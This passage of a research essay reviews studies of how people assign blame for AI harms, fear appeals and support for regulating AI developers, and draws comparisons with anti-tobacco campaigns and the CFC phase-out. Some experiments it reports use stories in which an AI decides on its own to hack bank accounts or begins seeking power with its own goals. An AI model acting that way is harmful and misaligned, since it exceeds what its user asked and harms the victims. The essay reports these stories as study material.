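*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that people readily treat a machine as a wrongdoer. The 513 participants read about a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater, used by a human employee, a company or a robot "who can take his own decisions". They judged the act about equally wrong in all three cases, and more wrong when the user knew about the pollution. The questions about the robot covered only its own conduct, not that of the farming company it worked for or the firm that made it.

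Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, included the developer as well. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to do so by hacking bank accounts. When the story contained only the user and the AI, 50 participants rated the AI at 80 out of 100 as a cause of the losses and the user at 42. They also blamed the AI more than the user.

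In a later experiment with about 160 people, the story added that the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the problem. Participants rated the developer at about 82 as a cause and the AI at 73, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but left those of the AI largely unchanged. So participants could see an autonomous system as a major cause of the harm and still hold its developer causally responsible.

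This result counts against a simple version of the concealment claim, that people blame a developer less when its machine acts by itself. Participants also rated the developer about the same whether the user had ordered the hacking or the AI had chosen it. But the developer had done something clearly wrong in both stories, and in the one with the obedient AI, the developer had seen the danger in its tests and released the system anyway to beat competitors. Carro and Lagnado did not ask about a careful developer. They also left the developer out of the scenario in which the AI was most like an alien mind, beginning to seek power and setting its own goal. In that scenario, participants rated the AI and the user almost the same as when the user set the goal.

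In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a second program that carried it out. The humans in the story behaved as before, but the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so adding the second program did not force them to lower the user's rating. This suggests that adding another non-human party can reduce the responsibility people assign to a human, at least when that human has done nothing obviously wrong.

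Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, also let participants blame each party separately. In three experiments with 1,153 people, an AI system rejected a job applicant or sent a seriously ill patient to the back of the queue. Participants who explained their judgment by citing the machine's part in the decision blamed the AI 1.8 points more on a seven-point scale, and the developer 0.3 points more. Lima and colleagues conclude that blaming the AI did not shift blame away from the developer in these experiments. They think some people may treat the machine and its developer as one party, or hold the developer responsible for the machine as they would a boss for a subordinate.

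Lima and colleagues also tried to make an AI seem more autonomous. They told some participants that the system had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This resembles the claim, common in talk of alien minds, that nobody fully controls what these systems learn. The added sentence barely changed how autonomous people thought the system was, and it had no detectable effect on blame for anyone. The researchers suspect that a short text cannot easily change such beliefs.

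Other work fits the concealment claim better. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, an experiment by Shank and DeSanti used stories based on well-publicised AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, participants judged the AI's conduct more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. This is different from taking blame away from the company, but the company may still benefit if each new scandal makes only its product look worse.

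In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, people who saw more of a mind in an AI gave it a larger share of the responsibility and gave the company a smaller one. The correlations between perceived mind and the company's share were about −0.2. This is partly because participants again had to divide up a total of 100 percent, so a larger share for the AI left less for the others. The AI's average share was only 8 percent, compared with 40 for the programmer, 35 for the company and 17 for the government. If the programmer and the company are both counted as the developer, the developer received three-quarters of the responsibility.

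However, people's views on who should pay for harm can differ from their views on who is to blame. In another study by Lima, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what participants had to judge. The students in Fausey and Boroditsky's study read about a fire and then assigned blame for it, so the wording affected how they pictured the event itself. Hou and colleagues' participants read about AI in general and then judged a chatbot's mistake that the articles hadn't mentioned. Nearly all talk of AI as an alien so far has also been general, so Hou and colleagues' result is the better guide to its present effects. Fausey and Boroditsky's result would be more relevant after a real disaster, when newspapers would have to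 choose between writing that a company's system shut down a hospital and writing that a rogue intelligence attacked one.

Asking people to rank who is responsible can also miss shifts in blame. Suppose a person assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to the developer, 30 to the user and 10 to the AI, and after reading an article changes this to 45, 30 and 25. The developer's share has fallen by a quarter, but the ranking is the same. Hou and colleagues could have missed shifts of this kind. They also put developers and deployers in a single category, which would hide any shift in blame between the company that built a model and the one that deployed it. Asking for percentage shares can create the opposite problem, showing a shift away from humans where there is none, because the shares must total 100 and any blame given to a machine has to be taken from a human.

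The type of governance determines which kind of answer is more informative. In a lawsuit over money, the shares of blame matter, and a developer gains from every point of blame that a jury shifts elsewhere. A licence or a mandatory safety test does not require anyone to divide up blame, so it is enough that people consider the developer responsible, however much they also blame the machine. In these experiments, people mostly did consider the developer responsible.

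The experiment also tested only a single reading. Hou and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to anthropomorphic language might have a larger effect, or that a small effect could still matter across a very large audience. Participants' prior exposure is just as serious a problem. Americans in 2026 had been hearing for years that chatbots think, understand and hallucinate, so even those who read the plainer articles had already absorbed a great deal of anthropomorphic language. If it had already shifted their view of developers, eight pages without it would hardly have undone the change. This kind of experiment can therefore measure only the effect of one more article.

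In Petersen and Almor's experiment, only students who knew little about AI responded to the agent wording. This suggests that newcomers may be easier to influence, at least in their view of the machine. Someone who first hears about advanced AI from a television interview about alien minds may respond more strongly than people who answer online surveys.

Experiments on the concealment claim have so far mostly tested descriptions of AI as having a mind or acting by itself. These descriptions made people blame the machine more in some experiments, but they did not reliably reduce the responsibility people assigned to developers, and in Epstein and colleagues' experiment they increased the responsibility assigned to the technologist. They also seem to have little effect on support for regulation. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions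 to AI*, found across four experiments with 2,702 people that describing an AI as autonomous made AI in general seem more threatening but did not affect which policies people preferred. These experiments therefore do not support critics who infer from a text's wording alone that it will make readers forgive companies.

The experiments by Epstein and colleagues, Petersen and Almor, and Carro and Lagnado don't test the effect of describing AI as something that arrives from outside, like aliens, because their stories all include a human maker. The closest evidence is still the experiment on Mrs. Smith's candle, in which participants held her liable for about $250 less when they read that the candle had toppled by itself.

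The questionnaires may also hide the effect that concerns critics. The concealment claim is partly about attention, and a question that lists "the developer" as one of three possible culprits draws attention to the developer, whatever the participant has just read. Lima and colleagues came closest to measuring what people think of unprompted by asking participants to explain in their own words how much they blamed the AI. Between 37 and 44 percent mentioned its developer or user. Those who mentioned neither blamed the AI more, even though the survey had asked about all three parties.

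## Studies of whether alarming messages raise support for rules

A frightening description of AI can help to govern developers if it makes people want licences, safety tests or limits on what companies may build, even if it doesn't change whom they blame. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a danger. Most of the research concerns personal health, so applying it to AI takes some care.

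### Danger and the belief that something can be done

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model, one of the best-known theories of fear appeals. Witte (1995) explains in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* that people who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they stop paying attention. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

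People who think they can avert a danger try to do so, as when someone worried about skin cancer buys sunscreen. Those who think they can't avert it try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that someone is trying to manipulate them. In Witte's model, the size of the threat determines how strongly people react, and their belief in a remedy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear. A stronger warning therefore helps only until the threat begins to seem greater than anyone's ability to deal with it.

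Witte expects hazards that are both dreaded and unfamiliar, such as nuclear accidents and radioactive waste, to make people afraid without any sense of a remedy. A poll near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl disaster suggests that people in that situation want to hear more about protection than about risk. On average, 40 percent wanted to know how the public would be protected if an accident happened, while 11 percent wanted information about the risk of one.

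The model fits political action less well than it fits personal precautions such as wearing sunscreen. Witte gives angry protests by people who live near a reactor as an example of controlling fear rather than danger, but someone campaigning for stricter rules on reactors would count the same protests as a success.

The largest test of such theories supports Witte's point that alarming messages work better when they offer a remedy, but not her warning that they will backfire without one. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 of a standard deviation, slightly more than the average effect in Jackson and colleagues' studies of robots and prejudice. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement that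 the recommended action would work or that the audience could carry it out, and 0.21 when it did not.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals did harm overall. They also found no difference between moderately and highly frightening messages, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison and the results varied widely. If the second finding holds, a campaigner who has already described a serious danger gains nothing by making it sound worse.

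*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two kinds of reassurance separately, using 158 comparisons that partly overlap with the earlier set. Messages that said the recommended action works had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that didn't. Messages that told people they were capable of the action had about the same average effect as those that didn't (0.29 against 0.31). These figures come from comparing different studies, so the messages may also have differed in other ways.

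About 80 percent of the messages concerned health. In the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, the subjects closest to AI, the average effect was only 0.06. Unlike getting vaccinated, making a power station safer is not something one person can decide to do alone.

### A stronger being and nobody to stop it

Russell's story of the alien email satisfies the first half of Witte's model, because the danger is enormous and threatens everyone. But the email contains no remedy and no reason to think that a civilisation able to cross space could be stopped. Witte writes that people fall back on what they already believe when a message leaves out the remedy. Readers of the email would therefore rely on beliefs about repelling aliens that, for most people, come from films.

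Judging by the meta-analyses, such a warning would probably have some effect, though a weak one, and would probably not make people oppose rules. Adding a remedy should strengthen it. But a remedy for AI almost has to mention developers, because any action that could prevent the danger is something a company must do or stop doing. "An alien mind is coming, and governments can forbid companies to build it until they can show that it is safe" is a more useful fear appeal than "An alien mind is coming" alone, and it no longer presents AI as an external threat.

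Bigsby and Albarracín's result on self-efficacy is encouraging here, since no ordinary reader can stop a company from training a model. If the result extends to politics, readers need to believe that a rule would work, but not that they are personally powerful. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing a warning that describes AI as alien and ends with a proposed law to the same warning without the law.

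### An article about risks and an article about benefits

A May 2024 survey experiment comes closest to measuring how alarm affects support for rules. About 3,000 American adults read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks, others read a similar article on its benefits, and a control group read nothing more.

Participants who read about risks rated federal regulation of AI development 0.21 points more important on a seven-point scale. They also agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. The article on benefits had no detectable effect on either answer.

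The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this filter to the control group, which had no article to read. The people who read about risks may therefore have been more conscientious than the control group from the start. But the readers of the benefits article passed the same filter and did not become more supportive of regulation, so the filter alone probably doesn't explain the result.

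The risk article covered harms such as serious errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write, but not extinction or alien minds. An earlier experiment used a sentence warning, among other things, that AI could end humanity, sometimes with pictures. Among people who saw a negative message of this kind, 55 percent supported the development of AI, compared with 58 percent of people who saw no message. One sentence may be too little to change anyone's mind, and the same may be true of a television guest's passing comparison of AI to aliens.

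There is some evidence that calling AI dangerous raises support for regulation, though the increase was small. The question was also general, and someone who thinks it important for the government to regulate AI may still oppose a particular licence or a limit on model size.

### The distraction objection

Many critics of extinction warnings accept that the warnings get people's attention but object that they draw it away from other problems. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The British House of Lords later took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The paper adds a complaint from poorer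 countries that the fears of wealthy people in the global North determine which risks count as important, while people elsewhere already suffer from misinformation.

These critics mostly worry about distraction from other harms, such as biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs. An opinion article in Undark makes the accusation that bears on the concealment claim, which is that the warnings distract from developers. It asks "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", meaning why the people who build and profit from AI lead the warnings about it, and suggests that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat is much less of a burden for them than dealing with the harm their products do now.

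A message can distract from either, both or neither, as these examples show.

| Danger | Message without a company | Message with a company |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | An alien mind is on its way | Anthropic and OpenAI are gambling with our lives |
| Present harm | AI is coming for your job | A company's chatbot gave dangerous advice to a child |

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the main experiments on distraction from other harms, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people in three rounds between February and June 2024, all of them American except for 1,500 Britons in the second round. Each group saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines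 in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not lower people's ratings of its ability to cause present harms, and in the first round those ratings rose by 0.18 points.

In one contrary result, from the second round, people who had seen the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in the larger third round and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Judging by that round's figures, a real drop of more than about a fifth of a point is unlikely. In every group, people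 thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or unemployment. It can't settle the whole objection, because a questionnaire that asks about present harms reminds people of them. The experiments on blame have the same limitation. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, which would have shown whether alarm leads to demands for rules, but their article doesn't report those results.

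### Attention and money outside the laboratory

A parliament or a newspaper has less attention to spare than someone filling in a survey. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that alarming messages don't distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

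The evidence on institutions mostly suggests that warnings about extinction have not distracted from AI's other harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the premises of the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown alongside discussion of extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of warnings about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more frequent after the warnings of spring 2023 than before.

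Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is also concerned with present harms, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on such harms.

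The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in the same month. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered issues such as democracy, civil rights and fairness. *Examining Popular Arguments* replies that an international meeting naturally focuses on global dangers, just as climate summits focus on warming rather than the loss of local habitats.

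None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in everything to do with AI surged after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so grants and searches concerning present harms might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. But critics who say the warnings drain resources from work on present harms need some evidence of it, and the grants and searches don't provide any.

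### Distraction from the companies

Much less research addresses whether alarming messages distract people from AI's developers. Evidence about attention to other harms can't answer that question, because a newspaper could double its coverage of lost jobs without mentioning who makes the software. People also often blame present harms on someone other than the developer. A worker who loses a job to AI is likely to blame the employer who deployed it. A warning about superintelligence more naturally directs attention to the few companies that could build it, provided the warning presents it as something people build.

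The closest experimental evidence comes from Hou and colleagues' study, in which a "Doomsday" reading alarmed readers but barely changed how they ranked developers' responsibility. However, people might still hold a company responsible while trusting it more for warning about its own product, since the warning can make it seem both honest and expert.

Trust in AI companies could reduce support for rules. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning advanced systems, and so were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures. These are correlations, and trust may be a result of people's views on regulation as much as a cause.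 But if fear and trust do affect support, a warning that increased both fear of AI and trust in its makers would raise support through fear and lower it through trust. Whether comparing AI to aliens increases trust in AI companies is an open question, and the answer may depend on whether the speaker works for one or has just resigned from one.

### Extinction, jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction can leave people's concern about present harms intact and still be a poor way to get them to act. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

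Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about existential risk came last. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, campaign and policy groups with a practical interest in finding messages that mobilise people. They advise talking about something other than existential risk, even though they consider it real and want the public to demand action on it.

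The test does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme". Participants picked the most compelling of four messages, but the researchers did not measure whether they would sign a petition or support a law. The method also yields only relative scores, so a message that finishes last out of 18 could still persuade many people.

Each theme had three messages, so one unusual message could change a theme's score a lot. A message about AI as a therapist greatly lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about average. A better message about extinction might also have raised the score for existential risk. That theme ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 in the paper's results, although the abstract calls it the weakest "across all demographics".

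Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. The evidence on fear appeals gives this explanation little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions about messages that mention death, and none held up. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own test, the message about weapons of mass destruction, which also brings death to mind, did better than the one about existential risk.

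Their other explanation, that people respond to dangers they can connect with their own lives, is more convincing. They report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. His family sued OpenAI, so it is hard to tell how much people were reacting to the death and how much to having a company to hold responsible.

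Job loss may be a less useful theme than might be expected from its score. People in focus groups cared a lot about losing work, but they rarely connected it with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In terms of Witte's model, retraining gave them a way to respond to the threat, but it placed no duty on any company.

### American opinion in the autumn of 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues based much of their case on the public's low interest in AI at the time. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries and found that they considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The researchers concluded that three years of prominent warnings had failed to mobilise the public.

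Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But the university's Brian O'Neill said that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others, a danger that comes from people rather than from AI as an external threat.

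A September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC gave similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 64 percent thought development was too fast and 8 percent too slow. Slightly under half rated competition with China as highly important, so the public seems to care less about the rivalry that features heavily in the models of an AI race than about control of the technology.

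Support for rules has also grown. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, found that 66 percent of Americans want more regulation, up six points since December 2025, while 12 percent want less. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents want more. The Quinnipiac poll found a higher figure, but it asked a different question, so the gap is only weak evidence that people support a specific duty on companies more readily than regulation in general.

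These polls can't show that warnings caused the change. The public resignations and talk of alien minds coincided with worries about jobs and disputes over data centres, which had become an issue in major election campaigns by October. A rise of six points in ten months is also modest, given that the heads of AI companies themselves called for slower development during that period.

Seismic's 2025 survey found that 42 percent of people believed AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent believed they did. In Navigator Research's 2026 results, Americans most trusted independent experts from outside both the industry and the government to regulate AI. Both results suggest that the companies' warnings have not persuaded the public to leave the problem to them.

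More Americans than before want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, according to Navigator Research, but it still ranks behind inflation and the economy. This matters for rules on developers because, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out, when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, politicians and organised interests largely decide the outcome, however people answer polls about regulation. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI, but 67 percent of adults disapproved of how President Trump was handling it.

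Two people the Associated Press interviewed for its story directed that concern at different things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, pictured a train of driverless trucks running up and down the motorway day and night, but didn't mention anyone who might have built them. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was frustrated with a president who she thought would "allow these companies to do whatever they want".

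## What happened when campaigns against other hazards named the producers

Campaigners against smoking had to decide whether to warn people about cigarettes or about cigarette companies. Florida chose the companies in April 1998, when it launched a campaign called "truth", whose main message to teenagers was that the industry was manipulating them. A national campaign of the same name followed in 2000. A 1998 legal settlement between 46 American states and the country's five largest cigarette manufacturers paid for it (*Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking*). The advertisements showed risk-taking teenagers presenting facts about how the companies marketed cigarettes and obscured their health effects.

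### Teenagers and the cigarette companies

*Confirming 'truth'* (Niederdeppe, Farrelly and Haviland, 2004) reports that Florida teenagers smoked about as much as teenagers elsewhere before the state's campaign, but substantially less by the winter of 2001–02. Florida later ended the campaign. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) reports that smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 had risen again among those aged 16 and over. This timing is consistent with the campaign reducing smoking and its effect later fading, though smoking in a single state can change for many reasons.

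The national campaign allowed a better test, because its advertisements reached some parts of the country more than others. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*, used surveys of about 50,000 pupils each spring from 1997 to 2002 and compared smoking trends with the amount of advertising. Between 1999 and 2002, the share of pupils who smoked fell from 25.3 to 18.0 percent. Farrelly and colleagues credit the campaign with about 22 percent of that fall, or 1.6 percentage points.

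*The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009) followed 8,904 adolescents across 210 media markets from 1997 to 2004. Exposure to the campaign was associated with a 20 percent lower risk of starting to smoke. From this, Farrelly and colleagues estimate that the campaign kept about 450,000 young people from trying cigarettes.

Neither evaluation assigned the advertising at random, and cities, where people smoke less, tended to receive more of it. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) describes a randomized study of seven communities, two of which received extra "truth" advertising. The extra advertising made no significant difference to smoking or beliefs about smoking, but it also barely raised awareness of the campaign, so the result is weak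 evidence that such advertising doesn't work.

Davis and colleagues then compared individual pupils and found that those who often recalled seeing "truth" advertisements had 25 percent lower odds of taking up smoking than those who rarely did. This evidence is weaker because teenagers who already dislike smoking may pay more attention to such advertisements.

The same pupils had also seen "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign that the cigarette maker Philip Morris ran from 1998 to 2002. It showed clean-living teenagers giving their reasons for not smoking. Pupils who often recalled it were no less likely to start smoking, and had 76 percent higher odds of developing an intention to smoke soon. Earlier research had linked the campaign to less hostility towards the industry. Few pupils recalled it often, and the two campaigns differed in many ways besides their sponsors. Still, these findings are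 a reason for caution about warnings from AI companies that describe AI's dangers but leave out the companies' own conduct.

It is less clear whether "truth" worked because it named the companies. The US Food and Drug Administration's later campaign, The Real Cost, concentrated on what smoking does to the smoker. Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, found lower odds of starting to smoke after that campaign too. In three randomised experiments with American pupils, advertisements about industry manipulation did not reduce intentions to smoke, though advertisements about the unhappy lives of smokers did in one of them. However, pupils in such experiments see an advertisement once or twice, while "truth" ran for years.

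### From disliking an industry to regulating it

It matters more for AI than for tobacco whether hostility towards an industry leads people to support regulating it, because a teenager can refuse a cigarette, but nobody can stop a company from training a model by refusing to use its chatbot.

In *Adolescent Support for Tobacco Control Policies and Associations with Tobacco Denormalization Beliefs*, non-smoking teenagers who thought worse of the tobacco industry were more likely to support stronger health warnings on packets. They were also more likely to support bans on smoking near building entrances, which restrict smokers rather than companies. But teenagers who thought smoking more harmful were also more likely to support these rules, and none of these associations shows which belief came first.

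Experiments on food and drink come closer to an answer. In *Increasing public support for food-industry related, obesity prevention policies*, Ortiz, Zimmerman and Adler (2016) assigned 2,580 American adults to different texts about obesity. One text described how food companies design products, place them in shops and advertise them so that people eat too much. That text increased support for many of the rules tested, including additive disclosure and a ban on advertising unhealthy food to children. But the control group read nothing, so a text on obesity that didn't mention the companies might have worked as well.

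For *Competing with big business* (2017), Scully, Brennan and colleagues had 6,000 Australians listen to mock radio segments about taxes on sugary drinks or alcohol, or about bans on sports sponsorship by the companies that sell them. One group heard only that obesity or alcohol was a serious problem. A second heard a health advocate argue for the policy. A third heard the same advocate also expose the industry's motives, call it untrustworthy and rebut its likely arguments. About two weeks later, those who returned heard an industry spokesperson attack the policy.

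| Message heard first | Support straight afterwards | Support after the industry's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy | +0.11 (not significant) | +0.26 |
| The same, plus a warning about the industry | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.31 |

The figures are differences from the first group on a seven-point scale. The industry's reply cut support by about a point in every group, and both kinds of advocacy partly offset that loss. Adding the attack on the industry made no detectable difference to support for the policy. It slightly lowered people's opinion of the companies immediately afterwards, but this effect was no longer detectable after the industry's reply.

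A more recent experiment modelled on "truth" had a similar limit. In the University of Michigan's *Study suggests food industry messaging should take cues from anti-tobacco success*, one-minute presentations about food companies' tactics worsened young adults' views of the industry, but the researchers left the effect on support for policies to further work. Dislike of big companies can even increase opposition to regulation, as it did in a survey experiment on climate policy among people who had been exposed to the idea that large firms cope with new rules more easily than small ones. Critics of AI developers often say that large firms would also cope more easily with licences.

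Anti-smoking campaigners have nevertheless settled on targeting the producers. A report by the campaign group ASH (2026) advises them to "aim all eyes on the culprit, not on the victims". This advice is harder to apply to AI. The "truth" campaign could cite tobacco companies' record of obscuring a well-established harm, whereas AI companies publicly discuss the worst harm people expect from their product. Accusing them of concealment would require other evidence, such as skipped safety tests or withheld results. The "truth" campaign's success also does not show that naming companies produces binding duties, because the legal settlement that funded the national campaign came first.

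### A danger from the sky with a manufacturer on the ground

BMJ's *Making Tobacco Endgame Inevitable* (2026) offers anti-smoking campaigners the precedent of CFCs, which governments got rid of "despite powerful industry opposition". Producers opposed regulation for the first decade of the dispute, but by the end the largest one supported getting rid of CFCs.

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. A single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules because the reaction doesn't use it up.

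Ozone depletion threatened every country by letting in more ultraviolet radiation. The radiation literally came from outside, from the sun, but only the companies that made CFCs, and the governments that regulated them, could prevent the danger. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the American company DuPont alone had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity.

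DuPont at first asked for delay, promising to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat but lobbying against rules in the meantime. Its customers acted sooner, starting with Johnson Wax, which gave up CFCs in its sprays in 1975. Other consumer brands followed, and American regulators then proposed to phase out most CFC use in sprays. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped to organise an industry alliance against them. In a 1986 position statement, DuPont said it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual, which left time to settle the science first.

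In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, far larger than anyone had predicted. Scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine had caused it, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the image of a hole alarmed the public in a way that a declining trend could not. In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits on production.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. It required industrial countries to halve their CFC output from 1986 levels by the end of the century. They also agreed to report their figures, restrict trade with countries outside the treaty, and review the limits as the science developed. Each government then had to impose binding cuts on its own producers.

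Early in 1988 DuPont's chairman was still refusing to stop CFC production altogether. A scientific panel then found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Three weeks after the refusal, the company announced that it would stop, giving up sales of $600 million a year, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported. In 1990 governments agreed to end production completely by 2000. Poorer countries had objected that they had not caused the problem, since industrial countries used more than 80 percent of all CFCs, and the richer countries agreed to pay into a fund to help them switch. Assigning responsibility for the common danger helped to decide who would pay and did not prevent an agreement.

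### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said that it had acted on the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe think it was also motivated by profit. CFCs had become a poor business, partly because the loss of the American aerosol market had left producers with too much capacity and flat prices. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. Refrigerator makers could accept the higher prices because the coolant was a small part of their costs.

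DuPont's officials also feared strict American rules if the industry did nothing, and they preferred an international agreement that bound their European competitors too. Historians differ on how far the company's support went. Smith (1998) describes DuPont lobbying between 1986 and 1988 for a quick and stronger agreement, while Maxwell and Briscoe say it publicly argued for a cap on production without immediate cuts, and accepted the treaty as the milder option. Falkner (2005) argues more broadly that companies help shape such rules through their control of technology.

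Substitutes change incentives the way a penalty does. In the race described earlier, a racer gains 7 but bears 5 of the resulting harm, so racing leaves it 2 better off than holding back. If a company could earn 3 from a harmless product instead, it would stop racing even without a penalty. DuPont's substitutes would become profitable only with the treaty, but once the treaty was coming, the company had a reason to want it.

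Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that public alarm, scientific knowledge and commercial interest were all necessary. A single case can't prove that, and it can't show how much it mattered that everyone knew who the producers were. It does show that people can feel threatened by a common danger while knowing exactly who makes it. Compared with cigarettes and CFCs, AI looks like this:

| | Cigarettes | CFCs in the 1980s | Advanced AI |
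|---|---|---|---|
| Main producers | Five large companies in the American settlement | Fewer than half a dozen worldwide | A small number of leading developers, with others close behind |
| Value of the product | Large profits, little benefit to buyers | Useful but replaceable | Very useful, with no equally profitable substitute in sight |
| Military interest | Slight | Slight | Strong, especially in the United States and China |
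| Certainty of the harm | Established long before "truth" | Cause still disputed when governments signed | Some present harms documented; loss of control disputed |

Uncertainty about the harm is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed what caused the ozone hole. But scientists could already measure the hole, and nobody has a comparable measurement of how close humanity is to losing control of AI.

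Military interest and the lack of a substitute are more serious differences. Governments did not fear that limiting coolants would lose them a war, but they may refuse to limit AI for that kind of reason. An AI company that gave up its most capable models would also have nothing more profitable to sell instead. Like DuPont, which worried about its European rivals, an AI company that accepts limits will want its competitors to face them too. It may sincerely support rules and still favor the mildest ones available.

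### A war against climate change

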